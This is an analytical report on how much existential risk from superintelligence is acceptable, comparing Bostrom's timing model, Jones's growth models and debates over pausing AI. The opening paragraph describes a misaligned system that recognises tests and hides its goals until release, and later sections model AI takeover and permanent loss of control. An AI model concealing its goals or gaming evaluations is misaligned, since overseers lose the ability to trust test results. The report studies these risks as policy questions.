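In the model, these tests are crude but informative, because a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail. A real system might recognise a test and behave well until its release. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that misaligned superintelligence may hide its goals and abilities, and he sees early signs of the awareness needed to do so in present AI systems. If he is right, the most dangerous systems might pass most often, and a series of passes would be poor evidence of safety.

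### Conflicts of interest

The best date differs from person to person. Under the simple rule, with the risk falling at 10 per cent a year, a frail man with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should accept a risk of 50 per cent. A healthy 22-year-old whose yearly chance of dying is 0.07 per cent should accept less than 1 per cent. If her chance of dying never rose, she would wait about 43 years for a risk of 50 per cent to fall to that level. Because it will rise, she should wait less than that, but still longer than the frail man is likely to live.

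How much risk a person should accept also depends on their health and wealth. Bostrom points out that people whose lives are poor or painful have less to lose and more to gain. At a 3 per cent discount rate, someone who expects life after the launch to be ten times as good as it is now should prefer launching now to never launching if the risk is below about 94 per cent. For someone who expects life to be no better, the limit is about 44 per cent.

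Many theories of public policy give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. Although poor countries have younger populations, he notes that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the medicine reaches everyone. If it reached only a tenth of the population and everyone else kept their present life expectancy of 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent. Yet nine people in ten would bear the risk and gain nothing. If the poor expected to be among them, they would have good reason to oppose a launch even if it raised the average.

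Bostrom also considers the view that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. This would favour waiting much longer, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose decades. He rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive today mainly because old age brings illness, loneliness and pain, which he expects the new medicine to remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

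### A gamble that would probably kill everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die in the launch. One reader used this to show what a threshold of 97 per cent implies. A gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same life expectancy as a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live that long. Nearly everyone would call the plan monstrous. But it leaves survivors, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the gamble.

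One reply was that the calculation isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. This describes the reasoning accurately, since it is only about life expectancy, but Bostrom did head his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". The gamble is also fairer than the second plan, because everyone faces the same danger and shares the same fate, whereas the second plan sacrifices most people for a few. This explains some of the horror at the second plan, but it hardly makes the gamble attractive.

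The timing model gives less extreme but still high risks. Under Bostrom's formula, if a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, launching after about nine years, at a risk of 32 per cent, gives the longest life expectancy, about 774 years. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to about 6 per cent and life expectancy to about 507 years. Someone who cares only about average lifespan should not wait that long, but many people would give up a third of their life expectancy to make the launch five times safer.

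Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. Several readers worried that survivors might instead live in permanent servitude or under torture. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97 per cent to just under 49 per cent.

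### Consent and what people want

Häggström mainly objects that the paper does not discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks anyone planning a launch should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the paper maximises. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Someone who believes in the calculation could answer that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and rejects it when a longer life requires accepting a high chance that everyone dies. His prediction is a guess, since pollsters haven't put such a choice to the public, but Bostrom has no better evidence that people would accept the gamble.

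A reader of the online version objected that, in the comparison with surgery, a planner seems to decide on the operation without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. He thinks one can study how a launch would affect various interests without settling who ought to decide. He also doubts that the people or institutions who do decide will be those with the best claim to make the decision.

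His reply is enough to defend the calculation, but not the comparison with surgery. A patient who chooses surgery risks only his own life, while a launch of superintelligence would put everyone at risk, with no way to opt out. Even a majority vote would impose the risk on the minority and on children too young to vote, who have the most years to lose.

### Children and the survival of the world

The same reader pointed out that people care about more than their own lifespans. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom considers family affection but thinks its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one that could save her.

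This works only for relatives who are already alive. It leaves out a couple's hope for unborn grandchildren and the wish for humanity to continue. Häggström objects that he cares about future generations himself, so leaving them out of the calculation omits some of what a living person wants. Bostrom replied to the reader that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. He also thinks AI could help people who want to live in a world they understand, by giving them better explanations.

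Another reader suspected that earlier generations, if they had reasoned this way, would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Under the formula, a medieval king should have refused an elixir with a one-in-a-million chance of working, because the chance of success must be at least 3 per cent. But his generation should have accepted a one-in-ten chance, in which case we would probably never have been born.

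The acceptable risk is much lower if the aim is for humanity to survive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* balances the danger of deployment against other existential threats rather than individual deaths, and concludes that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. Under the simple rule, if other threats had a 0.2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year and AI risk fell by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until AI risk was about 2 per cent. In 2003, Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

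### Longer lives without superintelligence

Much of the case for haste depends on superintelligence being the only way for people alive today to escape ageing. Several readers complained that the paper contains no estimate of the chance that ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by weaker AI, will greatly extend life in the next few decades. Others mentioned cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them).

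Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could make a much longer delay worthwhile, even before doctors had treated anyone. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years to launch, because no more people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait at today's rate of decline.

He also recalculates the best pause assuming that mortality falls to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system exists. If the system is five years away and the risk today is 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Today's death rate lies between the two he compares, which also suggests that 1.3 years is too short.

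But the calculation assumes a breakthrough and doesn't estimate how likely one is. In the discussion, Bostrom described progress in longevity medicine as slow so far and noted that hardly anyone chooses cryonics. He may be right to expect little from either, but even a modest chance of success should lengthen the wait somewhat, especially for the young, who have decades in which a treatment could arrive. It would lengthen the frail man's wait much less, so his interests and theirs would conflict more.

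### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects. Häggström sees this kind of caveat as a way to avoid responsibility, since politicians and AI companies may cite the paper as a reason to move quickly while Bostrom can say that he only followed one moral view to its conclusions.

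The paper lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be more useful. Badly designed rules could keep companies busy with paperwork without making AI safer. Research might move to secret projects, less cooperative countries or the armed forces. A treaty could tempt some countries to cheat, and the powers needed to enforce it could lead to totalitarian government. Campaigns for a pause could also radicalise some supporters and provoke AI companies into playing down the risks.

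A pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI ability if computers and algorithms kept improving while companies stopped training new models. Society would then have had no practice with intermediate systems.

Finally, a temporary pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the immediate danger would seem large and another short delay would seem to do little harm. Even without any weakness of will, the pause could continue indefinitely if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

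These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them and says much less about the benefits. He does mention that calls for a pause might increase funding for safety research even if they fail. But he doesn't list the side effects of racing to build the system, even though the first half of his slogan could encourage people to race.

The dangers of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading company uses its head start for extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the leaders are only a few months apart, which is shorter than many of the pauses he calculates. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of becoming permanent or moving the work to the military. A worldwide ban could close the military loophole, but it would need the strongest enforcement and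 would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban outlived its purpose. He sees more promise in a limited agreement, for example between the United States and China, to stop large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

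## Jones's economic models of growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's thresholds depend mostly on how many years of life people could gain. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones starts with income instead. He supposes that AI makes the economy grow much faster but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone, and asks how long people should keep using it. His 2023 working paper of the same name gives the full calculations.

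### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone and aims to maximise expected total welfare. Welfare in any year depends on consumption (the goods and services a person uses). While AI is running, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year (*g*), but each year of use brings a 1 or 2 per cent chance of extinction (δ). Jones stresses that he made up the two risk figures.

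The planner also needs to know how much a year of life is worth. US estimates put it at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption, which is about $40,000. Jones calls this ratio *v*.

To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger from *T* years of AI arrive at once, and that survivors then keep the same consumption for ever. The planner chooses *T* to maximise:

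e^(−δ*T*) × *N* × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))/ρ

The first term is the chance of survival, *N* is the number of people, *c*₀ is consumption today, and *u* is the welfare it brings in a year. Population and the discount rate ρ multiply everything equally, so they don't affect the best *T*.

One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent in every later year. At a 1 per cent risk, it also costs 1 per cent of those years, each worth six years of consumption, which makes a loss of 6 per cent. The extra year is therefore worthwhile. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and the planner should stop when:

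*v* = *g*/δ

At a 1 per cent yearly risk, she should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. At 2 per cent, she should stop when it is worth five years, but it is already worth six, so she should never start.

How soon *v* reaches ten depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. (Bostrom uses the same letter for aversion to gambling with years of life.) If γ is 1 (log utility), doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich she is, and she would accept an even chance of doubling or halving it. If γ is 2, she would refuse an even chance of halving her consumption, however large the possible gain.

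| γ | Best time to run AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

These are Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 per cent. At γ = 1.5, his formula gives about eight years and a total risk of 8 per cent. The formula therefore supports the one-in-three gamble only if γ is close to 1, and it no longer does so if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1.

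### Why wealth stops being worth the danger

Jones's formula for the welfare from a year of life is:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

When γ is 1, the second term becomes log *c*. Jones assigns zero to being dead and sets the constant *ū* so that a year of life at today's average consumption is worth six. The values in the next table come from this formula.

| Consumption | Value of a year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
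|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ at 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life by only a sixth. If the economy would otherwise stand still, a planner should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it. Jones's fuller model assumes 2 per cent growth without AI, so people would become rich anyway, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 7.1 per cent. With γ at 3, the limit is 2.6 per cent. Under log utility, where γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use higher values of γ.

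Like Bostrom, Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people. At γ = 2, someone with half the average US consumption should be willing to start using AI at any yearly risk below 4 per cent. For someone with twice the average, the limit is about 0.8 per cent. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also suggests that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

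### Why longer lives change the answer

In the fuller model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole extinction risk comes at that moment. Without AI, 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent and may also halve the death rate.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, same death rate | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
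| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even very cautious planners in Jones's model now accept about a one-in-four chance of extinction. Jones explains that this is because lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. An extra year of life in the model is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting, whereas a second car is worth less than the first.

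Most of the change comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of the death rate, so halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent raises the discounted length of life from 1/0.02, or 50 years, to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25 per cent risk cancels this gain, because three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Faster growth adds only about four percentage points at γ = 2. If AI gave people the 1,400 years of life that Bostrom assumes, the same formula would allow a risk of about 50 per cent.

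As in Bostrom's model, the result depends on AI being the source of the longer lives. Jones's planner also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that people who think extinction is worse might set lower limits on the risk they would accept.

Discounting the future less makes Jones's planner more careful if AI brings only wealth, but if AI also halves mortality, it can raise the acceptable extinction risk above 90 per cent. This is mainly because the planner counts people not yet born, and longer lives make every later population larger if the birth rate is unchanged.

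### Growth without AI, and pauses

Jones's simple model assumes that growth stops when people switch AI off. Tom Houlden's extension for effective altruists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, a planner with γ close to 1 should run it for 15 years instead of 37, and planners with γ at 2 or 3 should never start. This is because AI adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to get richer anyway. If AI brings 30 per cent growth, the ordinary 2 per cent matters much less.

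Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. If growth is 30 per cent after the pause, the pause reduces welfare by around 0.4 per cent in most cases. It raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 per cent. In the best case, welfare rises by 3.27 per cent.

A longer pause could achieve more. Houlden assumes that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10 or 20 per cent, and looks for the best length of pause. In the original results, the best pause was 5 years in one case and 13 in another, but for cautious planners it was best not to pause at all.

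That last result was wrong. Houlden's August 2025 correction explains that the code had stopped at a local optimum and missed better solutions. With the code corrected, some planners who had seemed to gain nothing from a pause should take one. The post still includes the old table, which could mislead readers.

An example shows how the error could arise. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 2 per cent, and a risk that falls at 20 per cent a year, using AI immediately raises welfare by about 1.2 per cent compared with never using it. Waiting ten years first raises it by about 3.3 per cent. A search that tries only slightly longer pauses can miss this larger gain, because a short delay postpones growth without making AI much safer.

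### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans cut back economic activity in response, which cost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount, but many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19.

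Jones's main argument uses the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that comes to at least 5 per cent of GDP a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent. He calculates that the best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67 per cent.

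| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. In a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

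These shares look much too high given the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth at most $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The formula seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. If it included the cost of all ten years, the optimal spending in the baseline would be zero.

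The case for large spending still holds if the risk is higher or spending reduces it more effectively. With the full cost included and everything else unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is a little over 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, the lower of the medians that Jones cites from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the best amount to spend is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Even people who care only about their own survival would have reason to spend that much.

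In his August 2025 slides, Jones makes a smaller claim, that spending $100 billion a year to reduce the risk is easy to justify. Over ten years, this would cost each American about $3,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would be justified if it lowered the risk by just 0.03 percentage points. Under the baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. But the first $100 billion might work much better if researchers have neglected cheap ways to make AI safer.

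In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also model a planner who would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible, especially if growth is fast and the planner discounts the future only slightly.

### Paying for safety and waiting for it

Someone can accept a considerable risk from AI and still want to spend heavily on reducing it. Suppose AI would bring 10 per cent growth, halve mortality, and carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction. At γ = 2, Jones's planner should adopt it, because the risk is well below her limit of 29 per cent. But if spending $50,000 per person could first lower the risk to 9 per cent, she should do that too, since each percentage point is worth about $100,000 per person. Both choices follow because people who are already well off gain little from extra consumption compared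 with extra years of life.

Delaying AI shortens lives because it postpones new medicine. If researchers can do the safety work while others are still building the AI, society can fund that work without a delay. If Bostrom is right that the most useful safety work needs the finished system, society may have to both fund the work and accept a delay.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a case where safety needs both time and resources. An AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the pace it originally planned. In this scenario its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it can match that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use most of the rest for safety.

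Gan's scenario limits the delay to 12 months, because a rival would otherwise catch up. Developing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Doing safety research first can reduce this to 8 per cent, even if the research is much less productive than he expects, but it gives up 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. If the research is even less productive than that, the company can't meet his limits on both danger and delay. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

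### What the models leave out

Jones gives extinction a value of zero, whether flourishing AI minds replace humans or nobody does. He also doesn't model a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. Including these outcomes would require something like the replacement ratio, and could raise or lower the acceptable risk.

The planner in Jones's model has no rivals. She can switch AI off after four and a half years, but if a real government did so, another country might keep AI running. Competing companies also have less reason than the planner to be careful, because most of the people they endanger are neither their owners nor their customers. He suggests that governments might tax AI chips to fund safety research.

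The models also assume that everyone consumes the same amount. Suppose that AI doubles average consumption but all the extra goes to a tenth of the population, who become 11 times richer. At γ = 2 and with no other growth, the average value of a year rises from 6 to 6.09, compared with 6.5 if everyone shared equally. The acceptable risk is then 1.5 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent under equal sharing. If Restrepo is right that workers' share of income will shrink towards zero, the acceptable risk could depend more on who owns the computers than on how fast the economy grows.

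Finally, Jones's planner knows the risk from the start, which a real planner would not. This matters because, under log utility, the planner would use AI for forty years if the yearly risk were 1 per cent but would never use it if the risk were 2 per cent. It could therefore be worth delaying AI to run tests like those in Bostrom's model. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while researchers can still make AI safer, and to apply calculations like his only once they can't.

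## How the weight given to people alive today changes the answer

Bostrom's timing model counts only people alive today, and Jones's planner discounts later generations. Someone who gives people in the far future full weight can accept a much longer delay with the same estimate of the risk. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), 23 years before his timing paper.

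### Why a utilitarian would accept millions of years of delay

Bostrom starts by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed, since stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support life. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars and that ten billion biological humans could live around each one. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if uploads lived there instead.

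Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny share of what the future could contain, while an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it. If the future would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would waste 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extra risk. Because galaxies last longer than that, Bostrom thinks cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

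According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, many writers now use the term for the value lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom used it for the value lost by delaying space colonization.

His exchange rate assumes that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it. A planner who discounted the future at 3 per cent a year would accept only about four months of delay for the same percentage point. The exchange rate also assumes that the catastrophe leaves little of value behind, which may not be true of an AI takeover.

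Bostrom ends the paper by considering someone who gives weight only to people alive today. If none of them will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person. He calls this a large disaster, but one comparable to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would not override every other cause.

However, he doubts that anyone can rule out much longer lives. Because technological forecasts fail so often, he thinks no one is justified in putting the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1 per cent. If they happen, some people alive today might enjoy billions of years of subjective experience. They would lose this if they died in a catastrophe, or if they died of old age even a year before the breakthroughs arrived. Someone who cares only about them therefore has to balance safety against faster technological progress,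 while the total utilitarian should always choose safety.

### Combining the two views

Most people care about both groups to some extent. The following calculation, which is original to this report, compares launching superintelligence now, at a risk *p*₀ of a takeover that kills everyone, with waiting *T* years and launching at a risk *p*ₜ.

- *L* is what people alive today would gain in total from a successful launch.
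- *s* is the share of them who survive the delay.
- *w* is the weight on present people. At *w* = 1, their welfare counts the same as anyone else's.
- *V* is the value, apart from *L*, of a future steered by humans or successors they chose.
- *r* is the replacement ratio, so a future run by AI that displaced humans is worth *rV*.

If people launch now, those alive today can expect a gain of (1 − *p*₀)*L*. If they wait, some die first, and the expected gain is *s*(1 − *p*ₜ)*L*. The rest of the future is worth *V* after a success and *rV* after a takeover, so lowering the risk from *p*₀ to *p*ₜ adds *V*(1 − *r*)(*p*₀ − *p*ₜ). Waiting is better if:

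*w* × *L* × [*s*(1 − *p*ₜ) − (1 − *p*₀)] + *V*(1 − *r*)(*p*₀ − *p*ₜ) > 0

Suppose a ten-year delay cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. If people launch now, each person alive today has a 90 per cent chance of benefiting. If they wait, the average chance is lower, because more people die during the delay than are saved by the extra safety. Later generations gain from the wait, so the answer depends on how much is at stake for them compared with people alive today. This "stakes ratio" is *V*(1 − *r*)/(*w* × *L*).

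| Chance of dying per year | Average chance of benefiting after the wait | Waiting wins if the stakes ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% throughout | 74.0% | 3.2 |
| 0.76%, then rising as people age | 86.7% | 0.67 |
| 0.76% throughout | 88.0% | 0.39 |

The first row uses the death rate in Bostrom's model, and the last uses the present world death rate. The middle row is the most realistic because it also accounts for the ageing of people now alive. If *r* is 0.25, as Christiano guessed, the future needs to count for a little less than present people's gain in the middle row, but more than four times that gain in the first. Someone who cares equally about present people and the future could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which death rate they use.

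### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the years before a launch, which people enjoy however the launch turns out. If life after a successful launch lasts 1,400 years on average, including the years before launch lowers the highest threshold from 3.2 to 3.1 and the lowest from 0.39 to 0.25.

It also ignores children born during the delay. In an online debate about delaying AI, one participant felt differently about preventing someone's birth than about waiting until that person is born and then killing them. Anyone who shares this intuition, even someone who gives no weight to generations that might never exist, should count these children, because a failed launch would kill them.

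Another catastrophe could strike during the delay. If other threats had a 0.2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, ten years of waiting would raise the chance of a human-steered future by only about three percentage points instead of five. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, cited in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are lower. He puts the existential risk over the next century at about 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. At those rates, waiting would still raise the chance by about 4.7 points.

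Finally, a delayed launch makes the long future start later. Ten years is one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, so this matters only if the delay hardly reduces the risk or *r* is extremely close to 1.

### When one side of the formula decides

If *r* = 1, an AI future is as good as a human one, so the second half of the formula is zero and only the interests of people alive today remain. A total utilitarian would then have a further reason to hurry, because a late start would waste years of the future without improving the rest.

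If *w* is very small, waiting is better whenever *r* is below 1 and the delay reduces the risk, unless the planner also heavily discounts later people's welfare.

If *r* is above 1, reducing the risk of a takeover makes the long-term future worse on average. Waiting could still be right, but only if it helped people alive today enough to outweigh that loss.

If the future gets no weight, *L* drops out and the better date depends only on whether *s*(1 − *p*ₜ) is greater than 1 − *p*₀. This is true whether a successful launch would give people an extra century or a billion years. Bostrom's astronomical benefits for existing people therefore make the choice matter more to them without changing which date is better for them.

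### If humans will not last anyway

The extinction of the trilobites may seem like a reason to worry less about an AI takeover. If something will eventually displace humans and any successors they choose, it may seem pointless to make people wait for medicine to keep humans in charge a little longer.

Let *q* be the chance that such a displacement happens early in the future even if the launch succeeds. (This *q* has nothing to do with the quality of life in Bostrom's formula.) Suppose that what follows is worth as much as a future after an immediate takeover. A successful launch then leads to a future worth (1 − *q*)*V* + *qrV* on average. A failed one leads to *rV*. The difference is:

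(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*V*

The reason to protect the future shrinks to 1 − *q* of its original strength, but it disappears only if *q* or *r* equals 1. At *q* = 0.9, the stakes ratio in the middle row of the table would have to exceed 6.7 instead of 0.67. This could change the decision of someone who cares moderately about the future, but not of someone who thinks a thousand times as much is at stake in the future.

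Eventual extinction also differs from early extinction. Trilobites survived for 269 million years before they died out. If humans and their chosen successors steered the first 269 million years of a billion-year future, and its value were spread evenly over time, they would lose about 73 per cent of that value. This would have the same effect on the formula as a *q* of 0.73, leaving more than a quarter of the original reason to reduce the risk.

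The fossil record and theories of competition make a high *q* plausible, but neither implies that it is 1, and a stable lock-in could make it low. A delay might also lower *q*, as well as the risk at launch, if governments used the time to agree on limits to competition. The formula would then understate the value of waiting.

### How much risk a pause removes

Barnett tested the case for delaying AI when discussing his argument from replacement. He assumed that AI carries a 2 per cent existential risk and that a ten-year pause would halve it. If AI-driven medicine could otherwise have saved the roughly 68 million people who die each year, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3 per cent of the world's population, while reducing everyone's risk of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point. Barnett added that even a two-year pause with the same effect on risk would lead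 to more deaths than it could be expected to prevent.

The ten-year pause is worthwhile under the formula only if the stakes ratio is above about 7, while a ratio of 0.64 is enough for the two-year pause. Barnett is right that neither pause benefits people alive today on these numbers, but a moderate concern for the future could justify the shorter one.

The reader Barnett was answering objected to his inputs. Barnett had taken the low starting risk from that reader's earlier writing, which gave it as a minimum that should be easy to defend, not a best estimate. The reader expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. But he agreed that pausing would be a mistake if it reduced the risk by less than about one point a year and future lives were given no value.

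Another reader thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could easily halve the risk by greatly increasing the total amount of safety work. At an annual mortality of 0.76 per cent, a five-year pause that halves the risk would benefit people alive today if the risk starts above about 7 per cent, so halving a 10 per cent risk would be worthwhile for their sake alone. Ord's estimates suggest a 20 per cent risk if human-level AI arrives, which would make even a ten-year pause that halved it worthwhile for them.

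Barnett replied that he doubted even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. He acknowledged that he had said little to justify this. His opponents hadn't measured the effect either, and its size matters more than most of his philosophical disagreement with them.

One participant suggested keeping AI at or below the level of top human experts for about ten years, under close control, and using it to reduce deaths during the pause. In the example with 0.76 per cent mortality, the ten-year wait would benefit present people if medicine prevented a little over a quarter of the deaths expected in that decade. OpenAI likewise wants to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people while continuing to build smarter AI. Under either plan, people would receive some of the medicine before taking the main risk.

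### What a year of delay is worth

Participants in the same debate made several guesses about how large a cut in existential risk would justify waiting one more year. The formula can convert each guess into a stakes ratio. The next table assumes a starting risk of 10 per cent and mortality of 0.76 per cent.

| Smallest cut in risk that justifies a year's wait | Implied stakes ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.69 percentage points | 0 |
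| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 67 |
| 0.002 | 340 |

One reader put the common-sense figure nearer 0.1 than 1 percentage point, because people care more about their children and about humanity having a future than about defeating ageing. His own figure was 0.002 points if deaths were the only harm from waiting. Another participant thought societies would settle on about 0.01 points. Barnett suspected that common sense was closer to 1 point, which is roughly the figure someone would reach by giving the future no weight.

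Barnett appealed to the fact that societies spend far more on healthcare and medical research than on preventing extinction. The reader answered that societies also spend very little on ageing research, so by this reasoning people hardly mind dying of old age. Barnett pointed out that much ordinary medicine slows the damage that makes up ageing, as campaigns against smoking do, and predicted that people would pay a great deal for a treatment that worked. The reader partly accepted this.

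He still guessed that people would say the death of a child or young adult matters five to ten times as much as someone missing the chance to live to 130. That weighting would change the result, because most people who die during a delay are old, while a failed launch kills people of every age. In the ten-year example with 0.76 per cent mortality, waiting is better for present people overall if the gain to those who would die during the wait counts less than about 70 per cent as much as the gain to everyone else. Barnett's calculation gives the two gains equal weight, which is reasonable if the medicine would offer an 80-year-old as many extra centuries as a child, but less reasonable if it would work poorly on people who are already frail.

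A further objection was that applying Barnett's standard repeatedly would be dangerous. A society that accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, each time to gain a year of progress, would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying itself within a century. Another participant replied that launching superintelligence is a single gamble, with no comparable choices afterwards. That answers the objection for superintelligence, but not for a series of technologies that each offered longer lives at a small risk to everyone.

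### A future large enough to outweigh everything

With Bostrom's figures, the stakes ratio is nearly 10^19. This compares the years of life in a supercluster holding 10^23 people for a billion years with 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive. No plausible value of *w* could offset a ratio that large. By his estimate, a ten-year delay would be justified if it cut risk by one in 100 million, even though about 600 million people would die during the wait.

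Shulman and Thornley argue that this kind of reasoning "overshoots" because it supports preventing catastrophes but would also require extreme sacrifices from the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. Many people also reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley therefore conclude that a democratic government can't use this reasoning to set policy.

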